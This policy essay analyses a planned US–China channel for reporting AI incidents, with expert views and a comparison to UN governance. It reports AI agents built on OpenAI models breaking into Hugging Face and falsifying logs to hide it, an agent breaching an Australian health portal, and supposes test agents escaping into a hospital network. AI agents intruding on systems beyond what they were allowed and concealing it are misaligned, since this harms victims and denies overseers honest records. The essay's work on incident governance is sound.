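President Trump dislikes the term artificial intelligence and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the two leaders agreed on his term, but the Chinese government did not use it in its English text. The difference could matter if an accident happens, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and by that definition no current model could cause an "SI incident". The White House probably means any serious AI incident, so the two terms would mean the same thing, but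 it would help if the officials who staff the channel wrote this down.

The announcement of a US–China channel for AI incidents left out most of what the channel would need to work. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), it gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would count or what information each side would send.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, several experts suggested how the channel might be used. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents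 from deliberate attacks, and said an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

Suppose an American company tests a swarm of AI agents, and some escape into a Chinese hospital's network. The hospital's engineers would see a sophisticated attack from American servers. Washington could warn the hospital and explain which servers to block and how to remove the agents, which would help even if Beijing doubted that the intrusion was an accident. A guilty government might also call it an accident, so technical details that stop the attack are better evidence of good faith than an apology.

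For that to happen, the company would first have to notice what its agents had done and tell its government. Triolo points out that both countries would need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for passing the reports on. Companies can be slow to notice an incident. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

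In November 2026, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had begun the work by establishing the dialogue. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he also expected them to exchange practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* still described the channel as under development. It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place.

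Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the September result may already be close to the most the US–China relationship can support, VOA reported. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to reveal much. This reluctance would limit an exchange on testing more than an alert channel, because a government can warn of an accident without revealing how a company trains its models.

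### Two states or 193

The United States rejects UN governance of AI but accepted a dialogue with China, its main rival. These positions are consistent because in a bilateral channel the United States can refuse any proposal without being outvoted, and no third country can later use the wording against it. China also supports work at the UN, so it can pursue both routes.

| Task | The United States and China | All 193 UN members |
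|---|---|---|
| Warn of an accident | Can share details in confidence, once they agree on a threshold | Could run a directory of contacts, but would share fewer secrets |
| Compare tests of new models | Oversee most of the leading developers | Mostly lack the staff and the access |
| Assess the evidence | Each may distrust the other's experts | Can draw on a panel from many countries |
| Spread access | Compete for partners | Can set priorities, but depend on donors |
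| Set limits on dangerous uses | Can limit themselves and their companies | Can recommend limits to everyone, but not enforce them |

An agreement between two governments is quicker to reach than one among many, and the United States and China have jurisdiction over the companies that make almost all the leading general-purpose models. If both required independent tests before release, they would change more than a UN recommendation could. But they have agreed only to talk about testing, and each fears that caution would let the other get ahead.

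A bilateral channel also depends on very few people. The 2024 talks lapsed when the American government changed, and the new channel is part of a package that includes tariffs, farm trade and rare earths. Either side could suspend it in a trade dispute, even though an unexplained cyberattack would be most dangerous during a period of tension. By contrast, the UN panel has a three-year mandate that no single government can cancel, although participants in a discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues noted that the Dialogue is only certain to meet once more.

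The other 191 UN members are not part of the US–China channel, but AI incidents can harm them too. After the attack on Hugging Face, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. The September announcement would not require the United States to warn Australia of another such incident. Their alliance may make a warning likely anyway, but many countries with hospitals and power grids online have no such relationship with either government.
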